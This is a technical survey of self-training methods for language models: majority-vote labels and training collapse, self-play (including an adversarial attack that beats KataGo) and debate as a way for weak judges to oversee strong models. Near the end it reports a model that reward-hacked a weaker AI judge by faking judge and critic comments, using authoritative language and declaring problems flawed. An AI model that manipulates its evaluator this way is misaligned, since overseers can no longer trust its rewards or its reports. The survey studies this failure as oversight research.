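The last column estimates the cosine between the two updates in an unlimited batch. It divides the second column by the square root of the true-with-true agreement times the majority-with-majority agreement. For Qwen3-1.7B, this is 0.834 ÷ √(0.842 × 0.831), or about 1. Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1. All five results are consistent with identical directions, but the intervals for the Llama models extend down to 0.92 and 0.94, which would allow an angle of about 20 degrees.

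In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B, the model's majority answer was wrong on 76 questions. The combined update still improved its expected accuracy on 82% of those questions, because the effect of the other questions outweighed the effect of the wrong label.

These comparisons leave out questions on which the model's answers were all right or all wrong, since true labels produce no update there. Majority labels can still produce one when the model gives several different wrong answers. With these questions included, the corrected cosine for Qwen3-4B was still 0.985, but the part of the update at right angles to the true one grew from 43% to 75% of the true update's length. This part should average out in a large enough batch, but in a small one it could move the model far from where the true update would take it.

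### Error coherence

Wilson and colleagues call errors *coherent* if they share a direction across questions. In an invented example, every question contributes one unit of push in a useful direction, and a quarter of the questions have wrong labels that each add five units sideways. The sideways pushes add up in full if they all point the same way, but if their directions are unrelated, they partly cancel and their sum grows only with the square root of their number.

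| Questions in the batch | Useful push | Total error, unrelated directions | Total error, same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 10 | 20 |
| 256 | 256 | 40 | 320 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 80 | 1,280 |

With unrelated errors, the ratio of error to useful push falls from 0.63 to 0.08 as the batch grows. With coherent errors, it stays at 1.25 whatever the batch size. In general, the ratio approaches

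ε × (sₑ ÷ s_g) × √(ρₑ ÷ ρ_g),

where ε is the share of wrong labels, sₑ and s_g are the typical sizes of an error and of a true-label push, and ρₑ and ρ_g measure how far the errors and the true pushes align with one another across questions. If ρₑ is zero, the ratio goes to zero however many labels are wrong.

At the start of training, the errors from majority labels were no more aligned with one another than those from a random reward. The true pushes were about 30 to 60 times more aligned, and their shared direction began to dominate in batches of roughly 40 to 70 questions, depending on the model.

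An experiment with Qwen3-1.7B separated the number of reward errors from their coherence. The researchers started with correct rewards and flipped some of them, so that the affected right answers earned 0 and the affected wrong ones earned 1. In one version they chose the flips at random. In the other they flipped the longest right answers and the shortest wrong ones, so all the errors favored short answers.

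| Share of rewards flipped | Cosine with the true update, random flips | Cosine with the true update, flips by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random flips don't change the direction of the average update. If each reward flips with probability ε, a right answer gets an average reward of 1 − ε and a wrong one gets ε. The gap between them shrinks from 1 to 1 − 2ε but still favors the right answer. When 30% of rewards are flipped, the average update is 40% as large as the true one. Flipping the same number of rewards by length turned the update slightly away from the true direction.

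### Where true labels still end ahead

The two trained models differed in quality even though the direction at each step was equally good. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B twice on the same questions, 256 per step, and tested both models on MATH-500 after 20 steps.

| | Gain in accuracy of a single answer | Gain in accuracy of the majority of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 23.7 points | 2.6 points |
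| True labels | 26.2 points | 9.9 points |

Majority labels gave 90% of the gain in accuracy for single answers but only about a quarter of the gain for the majority answer. Most of the improvement came from the model giving its existing majority answer more often, but training also corrected some majority answers. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of the hardest test problems. After training with majority labels, it was right on 13 of them (20%), compared with 7% from resampling alone. The model had not trained on these problems, so what it learned from other problems must have carried over.

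Larger batches would probably not close the gap. Doubling the batch to 512 questions brought no improvement after ten steps, as expected if the errors had already mostly canceled at 256. The errors may instead build up from step to step. Over nine steps, they accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would, though more slowly than the useful pushes.

### Why some runs work and others collapse

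The experiments differ in ways that may explain their results.

| Experiment | Questions per step | Length of training | Result with majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | 256 | 26 steps, less than one pass | Improvement, but less than with true labels |
| Wang, Lu and colleagues | 64 | About 540 steps, two passes | Improvement, then collapse |
| Shafayat and colleagues, DAPO | 16 | 1,200 steps, just over one pass | Peak at 400–600 steps, then collapse |
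| Wang, Wang and colleagues, AIME 2025 | 24 | Up to 240 passes through 30 problems | Agreement near 100%, accuracy zero |

Batch size is probably part of the explanation. Given the alignment measured for Qwen3-4B, the ratio of unrelated errors to the useful push would be a little over twice as large with 16 questions per step as with 256. But true labels worked well with 16 questions per step, and unrelated errors also cancel over successive steps, so small batches are more likely to speed up a collapse than to cause one.

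The length of training may matter more. Wilson and colleagues stopped after about 6,700 questions, while SRT peaked on DAPO after roughly 6,400 to 9,600, so their run may have ended before the decline. It already showed some warning signs. The gap between the majority reward and true accuracy had grown from 9 to 15 percentage points, while it barely changed when training used true labels. The randomness of the model's output also rose sharply after step 15.

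Repeating questions gives the same errors more chances to accumulate, and a set of only 30 problems has few other questions to outweigh a wrong label. But repetition alone doesn't cause a collapse. When Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the model settled on one answer to nearly every question, and its accuracy remained high. Once all the answers to a question agree, the updates stop. Repetition therefore makes the model settle on whichever answer is most common, which helps a capable model but harms one that is nearly always wrong.

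The collapses plausibly happen because errors that start out unrelated become coherent during training. If a model begins to answer "1" on many hard questions, the majority labels for those questions also become "1", and training on them reinforces the same answer. This would explain why easy questions, masked errors and fixed labels all prevented or delayed the collapse. But none of these experiments measured coherence during a collapse, so this explanation is untested.

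After 20 steps, Wilson and colleagues compared labels from the original model with labels from the current one. The original model's labels were right on 33% of questions and the current model's on 35%, but the original model's labels delivered only 63% of the true update, compared with 98% for the current model's. Fixed labels may therefore teach more slowly but be safer over a long run, because the model can't change them.

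Some errors are consistent with one another from the start. If a model's answers reflect the misconception that summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun, it will make related mistakes on many questions about seasons, climate and orbits. Wilson and colleagues expect majority labels to fail on such widely shared misconceptions, even with more samples or larger batches. They tested only math questions, where the models' mistakes were mostly specific to each problem.

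Agreement among answers rises in both good and bad runs, so a developer can't use it to detect any of these failures. Detecting them takes a few known correct answers. Shafayat and colleagues found that holding out 1% of DAPO with its correct answers was enough to stop training close to the peak.

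## Self-play: success measured against a copy of oneself

In self-play, a model trains against copies of itself, which act as opponents in a game or write problems for it to solve. The opponent improves along with the model, so few games are too one-sided to learn from, but the score no longer shows how good the players are.

### Why the win rate stays near one half

A model always scores 50% against an exact copy of itself, and comparing each version with the one before is only slightly more informative. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 0.2 in skill gives a win rate of 55%. If 20 successive versions each gain 0.2, the last one leads the original by 4 and beats it 98% of the time, but each version beats the one before it only 55% of the time.

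This sum assumes that skill is a single number, so that leads add up, which isn't true in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose version 1 always plays rock, version 2 learns to beat it with paper, version 3 learns scissors and version 4 learns rock. Each new version beats its predecessor in every game, yet version 4 is identical to version 1, and version 3 loses to version 1 every time. Against an opponent who picks at random, all four versions do equally well on average.

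Self-play does provably make progress under some conditions. In a two-player zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss, and each side has an equilibrium strategy that no opponent can exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, that strategy is to play each move with equal probability. In 1951, George Brown proposed finding such strategies through fictitious play, in which each new version learns the best reply to the whole history of past versions instead of only the latest. Julia Robinson proved that this works for every finite two-player zero-sum game.

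Starting from a single rock, and changing moves whenever two replies are equally good, the history develops like this:

| Rounds | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Best possible gain per round against this mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.17 |
| 15 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0.07 |
| 96 | 31 | 32 | 33 | 0.01 |

The guarantee covers the *average* of all versions, while the latest version still plays one fixed move and loses to any opponent that counters it. The guarantee also requires each version to be an exact best reply, which no program can compute in a game as large as Go. Even then, the theory guarantees only a strategy that is hard to beat. In debate, which is self-play before a judge, a debater can be hard to beat and still be wrong.

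### KataGo and the cyclic attack

Some researchers had argued that as players of games like Go improve, their strategies form fewer cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If so, a superhuman program should rarely lose to weak opponents. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had trained by playing against itself, and the rules of Go decided who won each training game.

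Researchers trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's neural network but had no access to its weights, and it started from random play. The first successful attacker led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

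A second attacker, trained against the patched program, found a more serious weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. Training this attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Search, which means exploring possible continuations before each move, helped KataGo but did not eliminate the weakness. The table measures search in visits, roughly the number of positions explored per move.

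| KataGo version | Visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched against passing | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched against passing | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it uses 4,096 visits per move. With 10 million visits, it takes over an hour to choose a single move on high-end consumer hardware.

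The attacker is bad at Go. Human amateurs beat it, it beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attack by studying the attacker's games and then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

In games that KataGo lost, its estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. In some games the estimate swung wildly before settling on a loss, while the attacker's estimates changed more slowly and were less confident.

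KataGo learned to make these estimates from games between copies of itself, so a 99% estimate is in effect a forecast for a game against another KataGo. The estimates were far off for the game in progress, but they may have been accurate for a game against a copy, which would probably have missed the capture too.

### Defenses and renewed attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was already under way. This worked against the existing attacker, which won none of its 50 games against a network from May 2023, even when the network searched only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, adding about 50% to the computation used to train it. It won 47% of 400 games against the new network at 4,096 visits, and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000. The defense had increased the computation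 an attack required, so a lot more training of this kind might have made attacks impractical.

In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defenses: KataGo's continued training on such positions, nine rounds of alternately training attackers and defenders, and a different type of neural network. Newly trained attackers still won 91% of games against the first, 81% against the second and 78% against the third, mostly with variants of the cyclic attack. Training against known attacks protected the programs from those attacks but did not remove the underlying weakness.

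### SPIN: a moving opponent with a fixed target

In 2024, Zixiang Chen and colleagues introduced Self-Play Fine-Tuning (SPIN), which applies self-play to language models. It starts with prompts and human-approved answers. In each round, the previous version of the model writes its own answers, and a DPO-style loss trains the new version to prefer the approved answers over them.

If h(y) is the distribution of approved answers and π_t(y) that of the previous version, ideal training gives

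π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) × (h(y) ÷ π_t(y))^(1/β).

Suppose 80% of the approved answers to a question are right, the model starts at 50%, and β is 2. The model's accuracy then rises to 67%, 74% and 77% over three rounds and approaches 80%. When the distribution of the model's answers matches that of the approved answers, the ratio between them is 1 and the model stops changing. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, also describes SPIN as provably converging to the distribution of its data. Because the target stays fixed while the opponent changes, the method should not cycle when training behaves ideally. However, it can't improve the model beyond the approved answers, and it copies any errors they contain.

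Real training can fall short of this. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a model that had already learned to follow instructions. The model scored 8.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a judge compares answers with those of a reference model. Its score fell to 5.6% after one round of SPIN and recovered only to 7.1% after a second.

### Self-rewarding models and the vanishing gap

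Self-rewarding models don't need approved answers during the self-play rounds. The model writes several answers to each prompt, scores them itself, and trains with DPO to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one. The new version then writes and scores the answers for the next round.

Wang and colleagues followed Llama-3.1-8B through four rounds and had a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, score the pairs. The gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank to a ninth of its original size, because the rejected answers improved along with the chosen ones. The two also became more alike in the model's internal representations. This weakens training, as the gradient of the DPO loss shows. With m as the margin, its size is

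β × (1 − σ(m)) × |∇ln π(chosen) − ∇ln π(rejected)|.

At the start of a round, the policy equals its reference model, so m is 0 and the middle factor is one half. The last factor approaches zero as the two answers' representations converge. The model then stops learning, whether its answers are all good or all bad.

Their remedy holds part of the comparison fixed by taking the rejected answer from the original model whenever that model's worst answer scores below the current model's worst. For the chosen answer, they train a temporary next version of the model and use its best answer if it scores higher than the current model's best. With this method and about the same amount of computation, Llama-3.1-8B reached a win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding. The remedy restores the strength of the training signal but not its accuracy, because the model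 still chooses the winners. If the model prefers a fluent false answer to a clumsy true one, widening the gap between chosen and rejected answers reinforces that preference faster.

### R-Zero: a challenger that looks for disagreement

In R-Zero (2025), even the questions come from the model. One copy, the challenger, writes them, and another, the solver, trains on them with majority labels. If p is the share of the solver's answers that match the majority, the challenger earns

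1 − 2 × |p − ½| − a penalty for repeating similar questions.

Without the penalty, a question earns 1 if four of eight answers agree, 0.5 if six agree, and 0 if all eight do. This is meant to favor questions at the edge of the solver's ability. But a split vote can also mean that the question is ambiguous or that the majority is wrong. The reward therefore steers the challenger toward questions whose pseudo-labels are least reliable. R-Zero estimates that 79% of the labels were correct in the first iteration and only 63% in the third.

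Later experiments disagree on how long R-Zero keeps improving but agree on the general pattern. In the longest run, reported in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 15 rounds. Accuracy peaked in round 4 and was lower by the end. They also fitted a small language model to each round's questions and answers, then measured how much worse it predicted the next round's. By round 3, the difference was zero, so the latest data contained almost nothing new. Common measures of output diversity did not reveal this warning sign.

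### R-Few, R-Diverse and J-Zero

Part of the problem is that the challenger can satisfy its reward without writing better questions. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the variety of word pairs in R-Zero's questions fell by more than 40% in 50 training steps, then rose again mainly because the questions had become much longer. The paper's method, R-Few, shows the challenger up to five human-written examples at a time and also trains the solver on human data. It uses 1% or 5% of a set of 232,000 examples. Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 53.7 on nine benchmarks with R-Zero, 55.1 with R-Few using 1% of the human data, and 56.7 with R-Few using 5%.

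*R-Diverse* (Li, He et al., 2026) found that R-Zero's repetition penalty fell during training while actual repetition rose. The penalty compares only the wording of questions in the current batch, so the challenger can reuse questions from earlier batches or reword the same problem, for example by turning a puzzle about chickens and rabbits into one about cars and wheels. R-Diverse stores earlier questions and translates each question into a short program to compare the reasoning they require. It kept improving for five iterations, reaching a math average of 52.6 with Qwen3-4B-Base, compared with 49.1 for R-Zero. Since R-Diverse still relies on majority labels, repetitive questions must account for part of R-Zero's early plateau.

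*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) replaces the majority vote with a judge that trains alongside the challenger and the solver. To avoid training the judge on its own opinions, the method uses preference pairs whose winner is assumed in advance. The solver's answer should beat the challenger's, because only the solver has trained to answer questions. An answer the solver builds from smaller subtasks should beat one it writes in a single attempt.

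They checked these assumptions with an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8. It chose the solver's answer in 88% of the first iteration's pairs and about 66% later, when the questions were harder. Answers built from subtasks won only 21% of the first iteration's comparisons, so most of those labels were probably wrong. These answers won more than half from the fourth iteration on, rising later to about 70–80%.

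J-Zero improved through all ten iterations, while R-Zero peaked at the second in the same experiments. With a frozen judge, J-Zero still achieved about 80% of its full gain on tasks with checkable answers and 60% on open-ended ones. This judge was an existing reward model that others had trained on a large set of curated preferences. So J-Zero needs no new data, but much of its success depends on outside information already in the judge.

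### Games and code as outside checks

Other systems decide the winner by something that training can't change. In SPIRAL (2025), a language model plays simple zero-sum games against itself, including tic-tac-toe and a small version of poker, and the rules decide who wins. SPIRAL reports that the model's average score on a set of reasoning tests with fixed answers rose from 34.0 to 44.5. The model's win rate against itself could not have revealed this improvement.

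In Absolute Zero (2025), one model writes programming tasks and solves them. Running the code shows whether a task is valid and what its correct answer is. The model's reward for writing a task is 1 minus its success rate on that task, or zero if it never solves it.

The next table compares these systems with those that rely on majority labels. All of them start from Qwen3-4B-Base. The two columns use different tests, so scores can be compared only within a column.

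| System | Source of correct answers | Average in Yu and colleagues | Average in Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 41.9 | 27.1 |
| R-Zero | Majority vote | 48.2 | 34.6 |
| R-Few, 5% human data | Majority vote and human data | 50.7 | – |
| R-Diverse | Majority vote | – | 36.7 |
| Absolute Zero | Running code | 46.9 | 33.6 |
| SPIRAL | Game rules | – | 34.2 |
| SPICE | Passages in documents | 51.4 | – |

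Outside checks did not by themselves lead to higher scores. Absolute Zero and SPIRAL scored slightly lower than R-Zero, perhaps because they train only on code and games, respectively, while these tests cover math and general knowledge. SPICE, which writes questions about documents and takes the answers from the text, had the highest score in its column. But these scores were measured after a few rounds, when an unreliable standard has had little time to harm training.

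Even with a correct check, a model can't learn what it never tries. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) compared Absolute Zero models with their starting models. The trained models solved more problems when they had only a few attempts at each. With many attempts, the starting models did at least as well, though their lead was not statistically significant. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from producing right answers more often, not from solving new kinds of problems.

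### Filtering tasks and grading answers

Such a system runs code both to filter out bad tasks and to grade answers. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) separated these two uses. One model acted as the proposer, writing short Python programs, and then as the solver, predicting their output. The filter admitted a program only if it ran and gave the same output twice. The solver was rewarded either for matching the true output or by the share of its 16 answers that agreed. The proposer earned more when the solver failed, as judged against either the true output or the output the proposer had claimed.

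They repeated the experiment in a toy language where every valid expression has exactly one whole number as its result.

| Filter | Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Accuracy: Python | Accuracy: toy language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 14% | 53% |
| On | True output | True output | 71% | 61% |
| On | True output | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
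| Off | True output | True output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Claimed output | True output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

With the filter on, grading by agreement worked almost as well as grading against the true output. Every Python run collapsed when it was off, including those graded against the true output. Without the filter, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on details such as the order in which Python stored a set. The "true" output of such a program is partly an accident, so a model learns nothing useful from being rewarded for matching it.

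When the solver was rewarded for agreement, it learned to give the same answer every time. Within about 200 steps of unfiltered training, agreement was nearly perfect and accuracy nearly zero. This happened faster when the proposer's reward used the true output. Pu and colleagues suggest that such a proposer writes cleaner tasks, which make it easier for the solver to learn to give matching answers.

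The toy language shows why the filter mattered. Every task in it had a definite answer even without the filter, and the runs graded on true outputs stayed near their starting accuracy. The fall to 18% is much too large to be chance, but the gains of 7 to 10 points with the filter on were measured on 150 test items and could partly be chance.

In the study's experiments, data filtering prevented collapse even when the rewards were ungrounded, but grounded rewards did not prevent it in Python without the filter. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* treats filtering and grounding more symmetrically, summarizing the study as finding that collapse is the default when either one fails.

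A filter that failed only some of the time was harder to notice. Accuracy on the training task was still 65% when the filter admitted 20% of the programs it should have rejected, but fell to 0.4% when the filter admitted 40% of them. An average that included other coding tasks stayed slightly above its starting level, so a developer watching only that average would have missed the collapse.

### What an outside check has to supply

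In these experiments, the check mattered most because it ensured that each task had a definite answer. A definite answer isn't always enough. The math questions used to train Shafayat and colleagues' model also had definite answers, but the model often got them wrong and was rewarded only for agreement, and it collapsed to answering "1". Predicting the output of a short program is probably easier, so the majority answer is more often right. Where the majority is often wrong, the check also has to supply correct answers to at least some of the questions.

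The success criterion also has to stay independent of the model. A Python interpreter gives the same result however the model changes, while a majority label changes with the model. J-Zero's judge falls in between, because it starts from outside preferences but then learns from comparisons the system generates.

Even a perfect check applies only to the tasks and games that self-play produces. With the strict filter, fewer than 1% of the proposer's late tasks entered the training pool, and learning stalled because the model had run out of useful problems. R-Few's human examples help with this shortage. KataGo had no shortage of games, and the rules determined the correct winner of each, but its copies exploited its mistake with rings of stones too rarely for those results to correct it.

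## Debate: success measured by winning before a judge

In debate training, two copies of a model argue about a question, and a judge decides which one wins. This resembles self-play in Go, except that a skilled debater can persuade the judge to pick the wrong winner. Some developers accept this risk because debate might let a person or a weaker model supervise answers they couldn't check alone.

### The protocol and its main assumption

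Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game with these steps:

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information.
5. One debater wins and the other loses, so each tries only to maximize its own chance of winning.

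After training, the model can stop at the second step and simply answer.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends on this one narrow claim, which the judge can assess without comparing beaches, prices or weather. If Alice had switched to Hawaii halfway through, she would have lost, because switching concedes that Bali is a better choice than Alaska. A single line of argument is good evidence only if both sides choose their best arguments, just as one game of Go is weak evidence about an opening move unless both players are strong.

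The proposal depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that experiments are needed to determine whether this is true in a given setting. They hope that, if it is, honesty will be the best strategy for both debaters, self-play will find this strategy, and the resulting models will be about as capable as models trained without safety measures.

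A simple calculation shows how much depends on the judge. Suppose each debater can give either the true answer or a particular false one, and the judge picks the true answer with probability w when they disagree. A debater's chance of winning is then:

| | Opponent gives the true answer | Opponent gives the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Give the true answer | 50% | w |
| Give the false answer | 1 − w | 50% |

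Whatever the opponent does, a debater does better with the true answer if w is 55% and with the false answer if w is 45%. So the judge only has to favor the truth more than half the time, but it has to do so on every kind of question the debaters can tell apart. A judge with a w of 90% in arithmetic and 40% in medicine would teach the model to be right about arithmetic and wrong about medicine. The win rate would be 50% in both subjects, so it wouldn't reveal the difference.

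### What a debate could settle in theory

Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play, debate lets a judge with only a modest amount of computing time settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Without debate, the same judge could settle only problems it can solve quickly alone or, when checking a single proposed answer, those with a short proof.

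One example is counting prime numbers. There are six primes up to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice claims there are seven. She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half whose count he says is wrong.

| Range in dispute | True count | Alice's count | How Alice divides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 6 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 2 | 3 | 2 in 9–12, 1 in 13–16 |
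| 9–12 | 1 | 2 | 1 in 9–10, 1 in 11–12 |
| 9–10 | 0 | 1 | 9 is prime, 10 is not |

The judge only has to add small numbers and check whether 9 is prime. For a range of about a million numbers, 20 halvings would be enough. If Alice had given the true count, Bob would have had no false half to pick.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. When two agents competed to convince it, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The experiment tested whether competing agents select useful evidence, but not whether a judge can resist false evidence, because a debater couldn't lie about a pixel.

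### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob could tell which half of the range was wrong. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests with human debaters and judges, in which debaters often could not identify the faulty part of an argument. A dishonest debater could construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the *obfuscated arguments* problem and had no solution to it.

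Prime numbers give another clear example of this problem. Suppose a number is the product of two very large primes. A quick test can show that it isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. To argue that the number is prime, Alice can divide the possible factors into ten ranges and claim, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he can't say which without finding a factor.

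According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), classic protocols make a debater lose if it can't identify a flaw in the other side's argument, so a dishonest debater can force a draw through obfuscation. In the calculation above, that would reduce w to 50%, and training would no longer favor the true answer.

### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the game so that Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true. Alice then chooses a subclaim to examine further and says whether Bob's probability is too low or too high. In the final round, she earns

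direction × (outcome − Bob's probability),

and Bob loses the same amount. The direction is +1 if she said "too low" and −1 if she said "too high", and the outcome is 1 if human judgment finds the claim true and 0 if not. Earlier rounds use the same formula, but test whether Bob's probability for a claim is consistent with his probabilities for its subclaims.

Suppose Alice makes ten claims about ranges of factors, and neither player knows which one is false. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. He gives her main claim, that the number is prime, a 0% chance, because he is certain that one of the ten is false. If Alice picks a range and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, for an average of

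0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Saying "too high" also earns her zero on average. She could get a positive reward by finding the false subclaim, but that would expose the flaw in her own argument. She also receives a small reward at the start if her main claim matches an outcome drawn from Bob's probability for it, but that probability is 0%, so her false claim earns nothing.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always produce probabilities that Alice can't, on average, tell from the truth, and that he needs little more computation than she does. The extra computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each step, so that number has to stay small.

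The method makes winning harder for an honest Alice, because Bob can defeat a correct argument by casting a little doubt on each of many subclaims. Her argument therefore has to be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong. In one example from the paper, the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. The majority is lost if a quarter of these positive studies are flawed. If the flawed studies are chosen at random, each positive study has a 25% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certain to be wrong, so ρ is 4.

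A proof with 100 steps that must all be correct is much less stable, with ρ = 100. If exactly one step is wrong and it is equally likely to be any of them, each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong, but the proof always fails.

If Alice can find only unstable arguments for a true answer, she loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true from false claims when the argument is unstable. The method therefore needs stable arguments to be useful, but not to be safe. A 2026 revision of the paper corrected an earlier version's definition of stability, which contained a mistake that invalidated the main theorem.

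Beth Barnes praised the formal work in Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) but argued that it shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Many useful arguments resemble the 100-step proof more than the drug studies, so the restriction could be severe.

The training signal may also be weak. To guarantee an honest Alice a positive average reward, the available reward grows by a factor of ρ each round, but the guaranteed average is only 1 ÷ ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the debate breaks down a claim. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, her guaranteed average is 1/256, while a single reward in the last round can be close to 1. Rewards this noisy could make an honest strategy hard to find, even if it is best in theory.

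### An attempt to train the two roles

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to use reinforcement learning to train a prover and an estimator in debates about multiple-choice questions on passages of several thousand words. Both roles started from the same small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Stronger language models checked the final subclaims. The estimator trained after every round of debates to reduce its Brier score, while the prover trained with GRPO after every fifth round.

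Neither role clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the prover's KL divergence from the starting model hardly changed. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the subclaims were barely related to the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could read the passage.

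Guan and Hou conclude that a strategy can be optimal in theory but not learnable by ordinary training, though they don't think this refutes the protocol. Their evidence can't establish their further claim that the failure is structural and not merely a matter of scale. In a run of 100 rounds, the prover would have had only about 20 updates, and the flat KL divergence suggests that it barely learned anything, honest or dishonest. The debates were also too shallow to test obfuscated arguments.

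### A weak judge with and without a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had more success with a simpler form of debate in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model acts as the judge. In this Google DeepMind study, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned to solve competition math problems, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training, judged its answers. The judge got 66.7% of the test problems right when it solved them itself. The model in training started slightly below that score but soon passed it.

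The researchers compared three sources of reward:

- **Judge alone:** Alice writes a solution, and the judge decides eight times whether her final answer is correct. Her reward is the share of verdicts in her favor.
- **Judge with a critic:** Bob, played by the same model, reads Alice's solution and writes a critique before the judge decides. If six of the eight verdicts favor Alice, she earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25.
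- **True labels:** Alice earns 1 if her final answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't.

With the judge alone, the signal is absolute in form, but Alice still learned to exploit it. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy rose and then fell. She began to insert fake comments from the judge or Bob, which appeared in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training and in nearly all by 60%. She also used authoritative language, skipped steps and declared problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

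To measure the damage, the researchers tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the truth. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right answers that it rejects. In an invented example with 70 right and 30 wrong answers, successful persuasion might change the verdicts like this:

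| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Average reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 65 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| After | 68 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 0.95 | 0.15 |

The reward rises by 0.20 although Alice's answers are no better. The judge now accepts right answers only slightly more often than wrong ones, so Alice can learn little about mathematics from its decisions.

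With the critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and Alice stopped impersonating the other participants. The table shows her accuracy on problems outside the training data.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Stayed near the peak |
| True labels | 77.3% | Leveled off |

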